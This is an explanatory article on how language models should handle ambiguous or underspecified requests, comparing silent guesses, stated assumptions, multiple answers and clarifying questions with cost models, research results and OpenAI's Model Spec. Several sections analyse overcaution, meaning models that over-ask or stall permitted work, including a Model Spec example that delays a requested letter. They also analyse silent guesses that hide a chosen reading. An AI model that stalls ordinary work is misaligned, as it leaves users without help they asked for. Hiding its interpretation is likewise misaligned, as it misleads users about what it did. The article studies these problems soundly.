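# Answering under a stated assumption instead of asking first

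## What is answering under a stated assumption, and what are the alternatives?

Answering under a stated assumption is a way for a language model to handle an ambiguous request. The model answers according to the interpretation that seems most likely and states that interpretation so that the user can correct it. The best-known alternative is to ask a clarifying question, which leaves the user without an answer until they reply. Both approaches avoid a silent guess, in which the model picks an interpretation without indicating that the request was ambiguous.

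### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An ambiguous request has at least two plausible readings that call for different answers. For example, a user might ask an assistant that searches a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". Linguists call this an attachment ambiguity, because the phrase "with a 20M budget" may attach to both genres or only to the thrillers. The example comes from *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), a collection of ambiguous database questions.

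In SQL, a language for querying databases, the readings differ by one pair of brackets. The query `(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20` returns films of either genre that cost 20M. Without the brackets, SQL applies AND before OR, so the query returns every horror film, whatever its budget, plus the thrillers that cost 20M.

Saparina and Lapata make the definition exact by calling a question ambiguous, for a given database, if it corresponds to at least two queries that return different results. Ambiguity therefore depends on the data as well as the wording. If every horror film in the database cost 20M, both queries would return the same list and the request would not count as ambiguous. The definition also does not depend on how likely each reading is. Zhang and Choi (2023) point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that many ambiguous sentences have one reading that almost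 everyone intends. For example, "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia.

An underspecified request leaves out a detail the task needs. The film request is underspecified as well as ambiguous, since it doesn't specify the order of the list or whether to show budgets next to the titles. According to *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024), all ambiguous sentences are underspecified but some underspecified sentences have only one reading, and writers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. For instance, *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) classifies under-specified references to places and times as ambiguity.

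The difference matters in practice because a model can list two readings but cannot list every way of filling a gap. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The request leaves open the food, the wood of the table, and thousands of other details. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table matters more than the food. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by counting only the details this user cares about and accepting any reasonable assumption about the rest. That is a sensible test of which gaps to mention, but only the user can apply it with certainty, so the model has to estimate which details the user cares about.

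### Five replies to the film request

Suppose the database holds nine horror films, two of which cost 20M, and three thrillers that cost 20M, with no film in both genres. Five films match if the budget applies to both genres, and twelve match if it applies only to the thrillers.

| Kind of reply | Wording | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | "Five films match: …" | To realise unprompted that the list rests on a choice |
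| Answer with a stated assumption | "I applied the 20M budget to both genres. Five films match: … If you meant it only for the thrillers, tell me and I'll add the other horror films." | To read two more sentences, and write back if the reading is wrong |
| Multi-answer | "If the budget applies to both genres, five films match: … If it applies only to the thrillers, twelve match: …" | To compare the labels and pick a list |
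| Partial answer, then a question | "These five films match either way: … Do you also want horror films with other budgets?" | To start with the five, and reply if they want more |
| Blocking question | "Does the budget apply to both genres?" | To reply before seeing any film |

The silent guess is the quickest to read, but its harm depends on how it is wrong. If a user wanted all twelve horror films and got the list of five, nothing in the reply shows that seven are missing. If they wanted only the 20M films and got all twelve, they can spot the seven extra titles as long as the reply prints the budgets.

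The partial answer works here because every film on the shorter list is also on the longer one, so the model can give five films that are correct under either reading. For many other requests, the possible answers don't overlap, so the model has to use one of the other replies.

A multi-answer spares the user a second message but gets longer with each reading it covers. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) use the film request to compare replies and train a model to label each answer with its reading. They expect at most five readings and suggest that a clarifying question may suit requests with more. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* that long lists are also awkward on a small screen or when read aloud.

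Research on ambiguity seldom treats answering under a stated assumption as a separate category. Berant and colleagues let their assistant choose between answering, giving several answers, and asking. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) sorts replies into clarifying questions, direct answers and refusals. Both schemes would presumably count an answer as direct whether or not it states its assumption. A reported rate of "direct answers" therefore does not show how often the model told the user its assumption.

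### The parts of a stated assumption

The model first has to choose a reading of the request. The obvious choice is the most likely one, but when two readings are about equally likely, it may be better to choose the one whose failure the user would notice more easily. For the film request, that would be the longer list with budgets shown, because a user can remove unwanted titles more easily than they can notice missing ones.

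The assistant then discloses its choice in a sentence that has to state the point on which the readings differ, such as "I applied the 20M budget to both genres." The phrase "Based on my understanding of your request" doesn't identify that point. Repeating the user's words is a less obvious failure, because "Here are the horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" looks like a disclosure but is as ambiguous as the request.

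The stated assumption can come before or after the answer. If it comes first, the user can judge the list with it in mind, or skip the list if the assumption is wrong. If it comes last, the answer stays at the top, where most people want it, but a user who finds a plausible title may stop before reaching the assumption. The difference is small for a list of five films but could be large for a long report or several hundred lines of code.

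Last, the reply may invite a correction. The invitation in the table includes the other reading and what the model would do about it, so the user can reply in two words. A user can object without an invitation, but with one they know that there was another option and roughly how much effort it would take to get it.

### Where the idea comes from

Designers of telephone systems faced a similar choice decades ago, because speech recognisers often misheard callers. *Miscommunication and error handling*, a chapter of Gabriel Skantze's thesis at KTH in Stockholm, illustrates the two standard techniques with a caller who wants to travel to Amsterdam. In explicit confirmation, the system asks "Do you want to go to Amsterdam?" and waits for an answer. In implicit confirmation, it says "To Amsterdam. From where do you want to leave?" and treats Amsterdam as settled unless the caller objects. A stated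 assumption in a chatbot's reply works like implicit confirmation, because it also treats the user's silence as consent.

Skantze also describes the usual way of choosing between them, which is based on confidence scores. When the score is high, the system accepts what it heard. As the score falls, the system confirms implicitly, then explicitly, and at the lowest scores it rejects the input. The first three responses correspond closely to the silent guess, the stated assumption and the blocking question.

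The parallel is limited because the uncertainty in a telephone system was mostly about which words the caller had said, whereas with a language model it is about what the words mean. Some older errors were closer to the modern kind, though. The Dutch train timetable systems that Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) studied in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* filled a gap in callers' requests by assuming that everyone wanted to travel today.

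Transcripts from Krahmer and colleagues also show that an assumption can be awkward to correct when it is disclosed inside another sentence. A caller asked for a train from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system asked what day he wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum. To correct the destination, the caller had to reject something the question took for granted, which Krahmer and colleagues say speakers find difficult. A separate sentence such as "I applied the budget to both genres" is easier to contradict.

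Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. When a question had several answers, the annotators rewrote it once for each, so that each version had only one. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" became one question about the London premiere (4 November 2001) and another about the general cinema release (16 November 2001). Over half of the development and test questions had more than one answer. The share was 47% in the training set, where a single annotator handled each question, so the count depends partly on how thoroughly annotators search.

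Min and colleagues preferred listing several answers over asking a clarifying question because a list gives the user a complete response immediately. Three years later, *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) took the other approach and attached a clarifying question to each of 5,653 ambiguous questions. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) calls AmbigQA the standard dataset for research on ambiguity and clarification.

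The dataset's annotators recorded which answers Wikipedia supports but, as Zhang and Choi note, did not label how likely each reading is. Berant and colleagues found some of the annotated readings implausible and filtered the questions before using them. A test that treats all readings as equally likely will make guessing look riskier than it is for requests like the Boston sentence.

### How models learn to ask or to answer

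Much of the evidence on these strategies comes from training experiments. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score, called a reward, is a number given to a reply or a whole conversation. For database questions, it can be computed automatically. Saparina and Lapata run the model's query and check whether the results match those of a reference query. Berant and colleagues use the accuracy of the final answer, minus a penalty for each clarifying question and each word.

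When replies can't be checked mechanically, developers often use preference labels. A person or another model compares two replies to the same request and marks the better one, and the model is trained to produce replies like those preferred. The choice can depend on whether the judge considers later turns, because a question has little visible benefit until the user answers it. One remedy, which M R and colleagues describe in reviewing earlier work, is to simulate the next turns with users who mean different things by the request, and to prefer the question that best leads to the right answer for each of them.

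That requires a user simulator, a program (usually another language model) that plays the user, because reinforcement learning needs far more practice conversations than people could reasonably take part in. The simulator is given the intended reading, which is hidden from the assistant. In M R and colleagues' set-up, it answers only what the assistant asks. The simulated user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) can also respond to a wrong answer with a one-sentence correction that points to the intended meaning without revealing the answer.

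Dutta and colleagues go furthest in controlling what the simulated user can say. Their framework compares every proposed answer with a fixed list of the user's preferences and returns any that the answer violates. If the assistant asks about something not on the list, the simulated user replies "Please proceed with your best judgment". This design makes the notice rate, the probability that someone who receives a misreading sees it and corrects it, close to one. Real users may well have a lower rate, and Dutta and colleagues say they did not aim to imitate real users.

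### Over-asking and stalling

Critics first complained that language models asked too few questions. *Knowing but Not Showing: LLMs Recognize Ambiguity but Rarely Ask Clarifying Questions* makes this complaint in its title, and the natural response was to train models to ask. But training data meant to stop models from silently guessing can easily reward unnecessary questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates practice dialogues in which the assistant keeps asking until a checker confirms that the user has supplied a value for every item on a hidden list. When a final answer is wrong, a judge attributes the failure to either insufficient asking or faulty reasoning, with no category for needless questions.

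Even without such training, users can also end up answering questions that don't make a model more accurate. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested how well models work out what a speaker is referring to. An off-the-shelf model that was free to ask questions reached an accuracy of 0.782, against 0.792 for a method that never asked. Its reward, which included a penalty for each question, was 0.486, against 0.584 for the other method.

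Over-asking means asking questions whose answers would not change the result enough to justify the user's effort. In *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes details from long tasks, graders flag an agent for over-asking if it repeats a question, asks for something the task already states, or asks at least three questions for a disproportionately small gain. Confirmations that a company's policy requires, such as checking a customer's identity, should not count as over-asking, and *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) separates them from questions the agent chose to ask.

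Stalling is a different problem. It is the delay in useful work when the model asks a question although it could have proceeded. Even a single well-aimed question is enough to cause it. Someone who sends the film request and goes to lunch will come back to find "Does the budget apply to both genres?" instead of any films.

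## When does stating an assumption cost the user less than asking?

The person back from lunch would rather have found a list of films than a question, provided the list was right or easy to correct. A question causes the user a fairly predictable amount of trouble. An answer based on one reading causes almost none if the reading is right and possibly a lot if it is wrong, so the better choice depends on how often the reading is right.

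### The expected cost of each reply

| Symbol | Meaning | In the film request |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the chosen reading is right | The user did mean the budget to cover both genres |
| c | Cost of a question | Reading it, replying, and waiting for the films |
| s | Cost of reading the disclosure | Reading "I applied the 20M budget to both genres" |
| d | Notice rate | How often a user with the wrong list realises it |
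| r | Cost of a correction | Looking at the wrong list, objecting, and waiting for the right one |
| L | Loss from an uncorrected misreading | Choosing from a list that lacks seven films |

Suppose that the user answers the question accurately and the model then uses the right reading. The question costs c whatever the user meant. A stated assumption costs s every time, and with probability p it costs nothing more. With probability 1 − p the reading is wrong. The user then either notices and pays r, or doesn't notice and loses L, so a misreading costs d·r + (1 − d)·L on average. Stating the assumption is cheaper than asking when

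s + (1 − p)[d·r + (1 − d)·L] < c

The expression for a silent guess is the same, except that s is zero and d is lower, because the reply gives the user no stated assumption to check. The time it takes to read the right answer is the same for all three replies, so it cancels out.

Suppose p = 0.8 and, in minutes, c = 2, s = 0.1, r = 3 and L = 30 (all invented figures). If users notice 90% of misreadings when the reply discloses its assumption, a misreading takes an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7 minutes of their time. Misreadings happen one time in five, so they add an average of 1.14 minutes to the 0.1 spent reading the disclosure. The total is 1.24 minutes, compared with 2 for asking. If users notice only 40% of misreadings after a silent guess, guessing silently takes an average of 3.84 minutes, the most of the three options.

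| Change to the example | Stated assumption | Silent guess | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 3.84 | 2 |
| Users notice 70% of misreadings after a disclosure | 2.32 | 3.84 | 2 |
| An uncorrected misreading costs 600 minutes | 12.64 | 72.24 | 2 |
| The reading is right 60% of the time | 2.38 | 7.68 | 2 |
| The reading is right 99.5% of the time | 0.13 | 0.10 | 2 |

Asking takes the least of the user's time if any one of these changes while the other figures stay the same: the notice rate after a disclosure falls below about 0.76, p falls below two thirds, or L rises above 68 minutes. At L = 600, which might mean a day or two of work built on the wrong list, users would have to notice about 99% of misreadings for stating the assumption to do as well as asking. If the model has already done something irreversible, a correction may not help at all, and the user loses L whether or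 not they notice the misreading.

In the last row of the table, stating the assumption takes more time to read than it saves. Compared with a silent guess, it saves (1 − p) × (the rise in d) × (L − r). That is 2.7 minutes in the original example, far more than the six seconds it takes to read. At 99.5% confidence, it saves about four seconds. A reply about someone from Boston therefore doesn't need to mention the assumption that this is Boston, Massachusetts.

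The time a correction takes matters less than one might expect. If users noticed every misreading, the stated assumption would take an average of 0.7 minutes, and r would have to exceed 9.5 minutes before asking became faster. In this example, a correction can take nearly five times as long as a question before asking saves time, because only one user in five has to make a correction, whereas everyone has to answer the question.

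### Horvitz's thresholds

Designers of office software used the same reasoning long before language-model chatbots existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

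To choose between doing nothing, asking and acting, Horvitz gives each option one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't, and weights the two by their probabilities. Each option's expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, and LookOut takes the option with the highest expected value. The best option changes at two thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

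Doing nothing is rarely sensible when a request is ambiguous, so only the upper threshold matters. In the film example, stating an assumption takes 0.1 minutes of the user's time if the reading is right and 5.8 if it is wrong, while asking takes 2 minutes either way. The expected times are equal when the probability p that the reading is right is 2/3, the same break-even point as before.

The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. The threshold for acting is higher when someone is concentrating on another task, because unwanted help is more disruptive then, and lower when they are in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm. LookOut let people enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. The penalties that Berant and colleagues set for questions and words can be adjusted in the same way.

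LookOut also made wrong guesses easier to correct. It showed the completed appointment in an ordinary form, which the user could edit before saving. Even if the date was wrong, the user was near the right part of the calendar. If the email didn't give a definite time, LookOut showed the whole week instead of picking an hour. Horvitz draws general principles from these choices, including reducing the harm from poor guesses, making the service less precise when the system is less certain, and letting users refine the result.

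These principles lower r and L without making the first guess more accurate. Showing budgets in the film list does the same for a chatbot's answer. An editable form probably raises the notice rate too, because the user has to look at it before saving, a step that a chatbot's answer doesn't require.

LookOut's questions didn't block the user's work either. If the user ignored a question, it disappeared after a delay that depended on how likely they were to want help. Horvitz studied how long people read a message before they wanted the calendar, but didn't report testing whether the thresholds saved them time.

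### The value of information

Decision theorists call the expected gain from an answer to a question the value of information. To calculate it, the model first works out how well its best reply would do given what it knows now. It then works out how well its best reply would do after each possible answer to its question, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of information is this average minus the first figure. A question is worth asking if that value outweighs the burden of asking.

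If a question would fully settle what the user meant, the value of information equals the expected time lost by guessing. That loss depends heavily on whether the user can correct a wrong answer. In the film example, a guess that nobody could correct would lose an expected 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes, so a two-minute question would be well worth asking. If the user can correct the answer and has a 0.9 probability of noticing a wrong assumption, stating the assumption loses an expected 1.24 minutes, which is less than the time the question takes.

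*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses the version without corrections. A language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want and proposes a few questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no. For each question, the agent simulates the possible answers, re-estimates the probabilities, and calculates the expected gain. It asks the best question if the gain exceeds the cost of asking. Otherwise it takes a final action, which ends the conversation.

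Dong and colleagues tested the agent with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone had in mind, for a reward of 1;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from patients' descriptions, for a reward of 10;
- choosing one of three flights for a user whose earlier choices the agent could see;
- shopping online from requests with details removed.

They compared it with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold.

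Confidence alone is a poor guide to when to stop asking, as one pair of examples from the animal and diagnosis tasks shows. Each question reduced the score by 0.05 points. With a 90% confidence threshold, the model kept asking until question 17 in the animal game, although it had named the right animal by question 8, when its confidence was 55%. With the patient, it stopped after nine questions and gave a wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent stopped at question 8 in the game but continued to question 13 with the patient, because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

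Averages on these two tasks show the same pattern, but with smaller differences. The combined score works out as the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 9.07 using the value-of-information method, 8.30 using the best fixed number of questions, and 7.84 using the best confidence threshold. With a penalty of 0.01, asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher than the value-of-information method, 14.40 against 14.14. On flights, the method matched the reward from asking four questions with about 1.5 questions.

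The method is designed to avoid needless questions, but it did worse when the penalty for each question was high. In a separate comparison with Gemini on the animal and diagnosis tasks, it beat every alternative at penalties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, but at 0.10 it fell 0.90 points behind a tuned confidence threshold. At 0.20, never asking scored 0 and the method scored −0.96, because it kept asking when it should have guessed. One possible reason is that the agent picks the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is likely to be too high.

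### Allowing for corrections

REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, is closer to the inequality because it compares asking first with answering first and possibly being corrected. Its test used a simulated user and ambiguous questions derived from AmbigQA. In one condition the first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it.

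With a small Llama model and the largest allowance for message length, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when answers were final. When corrections were possible, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its final answers were about as good (0.55 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1). An ordinary prompted agent asked more questions when corrections were possible, 4.5 instead of 3.8.

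Stating assumptions did not always reduce the user's work. With the smallest length allowance, REVOIR's questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but the user made 1.25 corrections, so the total number of clarifications rose slightly. Answer quality improved from 0.54 to 0.56.

REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of its most likely reading, or 1 − p instead of (1 − p)·d. This sets d to 1, which assumes that users notice every misreading. Its simulated user does check every answer against the intended meaning, but human annotators would have accepted 10 of 18 answers that the simulator rejected, including several that contradicted the intended meaning. In the film example, an assistant that assumes d = 1 would put the stated assumption at 0.7 minutes. If users actually noticed only 70% of misreadings, the correct figure would be 2.32 minutes, and the assistant should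 have asked.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality assumes that the user can answer the question, but someone may not know whether they mind more expensive horror films until they see the titles. If a fraction k of users can't answer, the model still has to guess for them after they have spent time on the question. Stating an assumption then takes less time than asking if it takes users less than c/(1 − k) on average, instead of less than c. If one user in five can't answer, the limit in the example rises from 2 minutes to 2.5.

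REVOIR's developers had the simulated user respond to 20% of clarification turns with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." When answers were final, REVOIR still produced the best answers of the methods compared. As they raised the share towards 90%, the ordinary prompted agents got noticeably worse, but REVOIR did not. However, these simulated users were inattentive, and a person who doesn't know how to answer a clarifying question may learn more from seeing an answer than from any question.

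The model also has to estimate p, and its estimate may be wrong. If it puts the chance that its reading is right at 80% and the true figure is 60%, it will calculate an expected loss of 1.24 minutes of the user's time instead of 2.38. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes are more serious. These errors do the most harm near the break-even point. If L is 600 minutes, asking is better at both 60% and 80%, so the error doesn't change the choice.

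Requests with several unclear points are harder still. If a request has five independent gaps and the model fills each correctly 80% of the time, all five will be right only 33% of the time. Applying the inequality to each gap separately would ignore that a user can answer five questions in one message or correct two mistakes at once, and that any single assumption is easier to overlook as the disclosure gets longer.

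Looking only one question ahead can also give the wrong result. Suppose a train ticket could be for either of two dates and either of two destinations, all equally likely, and is worth 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. A guess is worth 0.25 on average, and knowing the date raises this to 0.5. If each question subtracts 0.3, asking only about the date seems worse than guessing. But asking both questions raises the value to 1 and subtracts 0.6, leaving 0.4, which is better than guessing. Dong and colleagues' agent and REVOIR both look one question ahead, so either could miss a case like this.

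### Readings that lead to different answers

Ambiguous wording alone doesn't justify a question. When both readings of the film request return the same list, the value-of-information calculation puts the gain from asking at zero, because the model would send the same reply whatever the user said. Leaving aside the burden of asking, an accurate answer can't have negative value, since the model could always send the reply it had planned.

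Methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty don't account for whether doing so will improve the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tested a version of REVOIR that asked questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning, whether or not this improved the answer. With the small Llama model and the largest length allowance, this version asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.54 when answers were final, while the original asked 5.6 and scored 0.55.

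Whether asking helps also depends on which answers the model can give. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that can give both answers can choose between asking which film the user means and assuming one. If it can give only the 2016 answer, asking won't help a user who means the 1967 film. The paper calls the range of valid answers world ambiguity, and the part of it that a given model can supply model ambiguity.

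Like Saparina and Lapata, they count readings by their results. A rewritten question counts as a clarification if it has exactly one answer and that answer is also valid for the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" fails because its one answer isn't valid for the original question about the snake. Two rewrites that both have the answer Holloway count as the same reading, even if their wording differs.

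Tang and colleagues test which answers a model can supply by asking it several times to list the plausible ones. For each candidate, the model writes a more specific question that should have that answer, then tries to answer it. The method keeps the candidate if the model reliably gives that answer. On AmbigQA, larger models could supply more of the valid answers, but even the strongest one tested fell well short of the full set.

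Under the resulting rule, a model declines if it can supply no valid answer, answers if it can supply one, and asks if it can supply more. Across models and datasets, decisions based on the estimated set of answers were the most accurate overall. Just telling a model to follow the rule brought little consistent improvement, so the benefit seems to come from working out the answers before choosing what to do.

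The rule is less useful for choosing between asking and stating an assumption. It treats all readings alike, so a model that is 99% sure which film the user means would still ask. It also ignores readings that a model recognises but can't answer, a limitation Tang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that can identify the 1967 film but not its cast could ask which film the user meant, and say it can't answer if they meant that one. That would be better than giving them the wrong name. Answering "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson" is almost as good at keeping the user from being misled, and doesn't make them wait, as long as they notice the year.

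## What are current models told to do with an unclear request, and what do they do?

A developer can't predict how much trouble a misreading would cause each user, so it has to write a general instruction and let the model estimate this case by case. OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Between 2024 and 2025, its rule for unclear requests moved from asking first towards answering first.

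### The Model Spec's rule in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024 so that people could discuss the choices involved in shaping a model's behaviour (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). In the draft, OpenAI preferred that models ask rather than guess when a request was very unclear.

By February 2025, the rule's title put assumptions first. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by thezvi, lists it as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". "When appropriate" could apply to both halves or only to the questions. The rule says the model should typically "take a stab" at the request. If a question would be trivial, the model may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct. The order of the films is trivial in this sense, because a user who dislikes it loses very little.

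The rule is a guideline, the weakest of five levels of authority in the Model Spec. According to the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), users and developers can override a guideline without mentioning it, through context or their history with the model. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Similarly, a user who has answered several questions with "just pick one" has presumably told the model to stop asking.

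OpenAI is more cautious about actions. The February 2025 version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such errors, the model should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants and ask questions as appropriate, which amounts to a rough value-of-information test. This advice was still there in April and October (OpenAI, 2025).

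### How the Model Spec treats disclosure

The October 2025 version also covers uncertainty in general and lists ambiguity about the user's intent among its causes. The model should mention its uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does. OpenAI ranks five possible outcomes from best to worst. If a question replaces "no answer" in that ranking, the order matches the one in the film example.

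| OpenAI's ranking | Equivalent for the film request | Minutes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | Silent guess, right reading | 0 |
| Hedged right answer | Stated assumption, right reading | 0.1 |
| No answer | Blocking question | 2 |
| Hedged wrong answer | Stated assumption, wrong reading | 5.8 |
| Confident wrong answer | Silent guess, wrong reading | 19.2 |

The match is loose, because a user who answers a clarifying question does eventually get the films. The ranking also doesn't determine which reply the model should choose. A stated assumption ranks second if it is right and fourth if it is wrong, so whether it is better than a certain third place depends on how likely it is to be right.

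OpenAI gives partial credit for disclosure in some of its graded examples. In one, the model gets a hard maths problem wrong but admits that it relied on an assumption it wasn't sure about. OpenAI marks this as having "minor issues", whereas the same wrong answer given confidently is a violation. Needless hedging is also a minor issue, such as adding "If I remember correctly" to a well-known hash value that the model gives correctly. These examples concern facts and calculations, but the same logic would count against a reply that specified Boston, Massachusetts, to someone who is obviously from there.

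OpenAI's suggested wording is less helpful for ambiguous requests. When the source of the uncertainty might matter, OpenAI recommends phrases such as "If I understand what you mean", which wouldn't tell the user in the film example that the budget was the difficulty.

The October 2025 version also contains cases where stating an assumption isn't the right response:

- When a program will consume the output, the model should follow instructions such as "provide just the translation" without comment, which leaves nowhere to disclose a choice.
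- When the model can't tell whether a message continues the conversation or changes the subject, it should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies.
- When a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the model should point this out, even if the request is clear.

OpenAI illustrates the last case with a user who wants to resign the next day and asks for a resignation letter, after saying earlier that they were saving for a home and needed a stable income. The approved reply raises the conflict before drafting anything, and OpenAI counts just writing the letter as a violation. The approved reply stalls even though the request has only one reading. The model could have written the letter and put the warning above it, since a draft does no harm until the user sends it.

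### The October 2026 version

In August 2026, OpenAI updated the Model Spec and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, among other changes, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October, it reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI considers faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the framework.

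According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new version of the spec favours giving multiple answers to an ambiguous question, covering all the possibilities if the model can. The model should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and it should check with users who might not stand by their request on reflection. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the user's judgement with the model's, as a silent guess does on a smaller scale.

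The new version also allows stated assumptions in at least one example. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who wants help comparing job offers and has said before that predictable hours matter to them. GPT may use that priority as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

Other examples concern when GPT should fill a gap without asking. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports one in which a user wants a marketing plan for the next three to five years. GPT should use the names of the three restaurants the user mentioned in earlier conversations instead of asking which business the plan is for. In another, a user has asked GPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If they then ask for a chocolate fondant, GPT should ask them to confirm once before ordering it. If they want cupcakes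 for their child's class, it should ask nothing, presumably because the instruction wasn't meant to cover them.

thezvi also notes that GPT should work context into its replies silently or naturally where possible, which seems to conflict with making assumptions visible. One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the answer itself reveals the choice. A marketing plan that names the wrong restaurants shows the mistake on its first page. A preference for predictable hours could move one job above another without leaving any trace, so GPT needs to mention it.

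Telling the user about an assumption is not always enough to justify it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks GPT to order chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby, and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants GPT to find a restaurant, mention the allergy to the user, and ask whether to add a note about it before ordering. It rejects a reply that ignores the allergy. It also rejects one that adds the note without asking, even though GPT then tells the user that the dish will come without peanuts. OpenAI objects that GPT passed on private information outside the setting in which the user had shared it. The restaurant already has that information by the time the user reads the reply.

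thezvi finds the example odd, because pad Thai normally contains crushed peanuts and few people with a severe allergy would order it from an unfamiliar restaurant. His broader criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The criticism applies to the takeaway, where a wrong guess could be dangerous and a question takes seconds. Neither this example nor the cupcakes would help a model decide about the film request, where the two readings are both reasonable and the harm is moderate.

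GPT also shouldn't infer some preferences. When a user asks about a Supreme Court decision, GPT should present both sides, even if the user once described themselves as a committed Democrat. As Infobae reports, users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but GPT shouldn't assume they want one.

The new version may make misreadings harder to track because it groups misaligned goals, which include misunderstanding the task, with errors in carrying it out, under failures that originate with GPT. The 2025 versions separated the two, and thezvi would have kept them apart. The distinction is useful because asking a question or stating an assumption can prevent harm from a misreading, but not from an arithmetic mistake by a model that understood the request.

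### Advice to developers and changes to products

OpenAI's GPT-5 prompting guide for developers includes sample instructions for an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. The agent should choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document the assumption afterwards. These samples don't show what OpenAI rewarded in training. If anything, a developer needs such an instruction only when the model doesn't reliably behave that way without it.

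In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can show a plan at the start of its work so that the user can redirect it partway through, according to OpenAI's notes as collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A plan that includes "apply the 20M budget to both genres" would work as a stated assumption. A user who is watching could correct it in less time than a finished list, but the person who has gone to lunch would still return to the wrong films.

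Other product changes could discourage models from stating their assumptions. In the same month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats, and later to reduce teaser phrases such as "If you want…". In October, it made GPT-6's replies more concise for people on the Free and Go plans. A stated assumption is a kind of caveat, and "If you meant only the thrillers, tell me" resembles a teaser. A model that learns to cut such sentences might cut the useful ones too, though OpenAI doesn't mention testing for this in its notes.

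### How models answer ambiguous questions

*Knowing but Not Showing*, by Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie of Cornell University, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which were ambiguous. Six of the models were from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. In one test the models responded to the questions, and in another they only had to say whether each question was ambiguous. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, then checked whether each reply in the first test contained an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal.

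Without supporting passages, the models asked for clarification in 0.2% to 4.9% of replies to ambiguous questions and gave an answer in 86% to 99.5%. Yet most of the models labelled a majority of the same questions ambiguous when asked directly. The table gives results for six of the models, all without supporting passages.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called unambiguous questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about unambiguous questions |
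|---|---|---|---|---|
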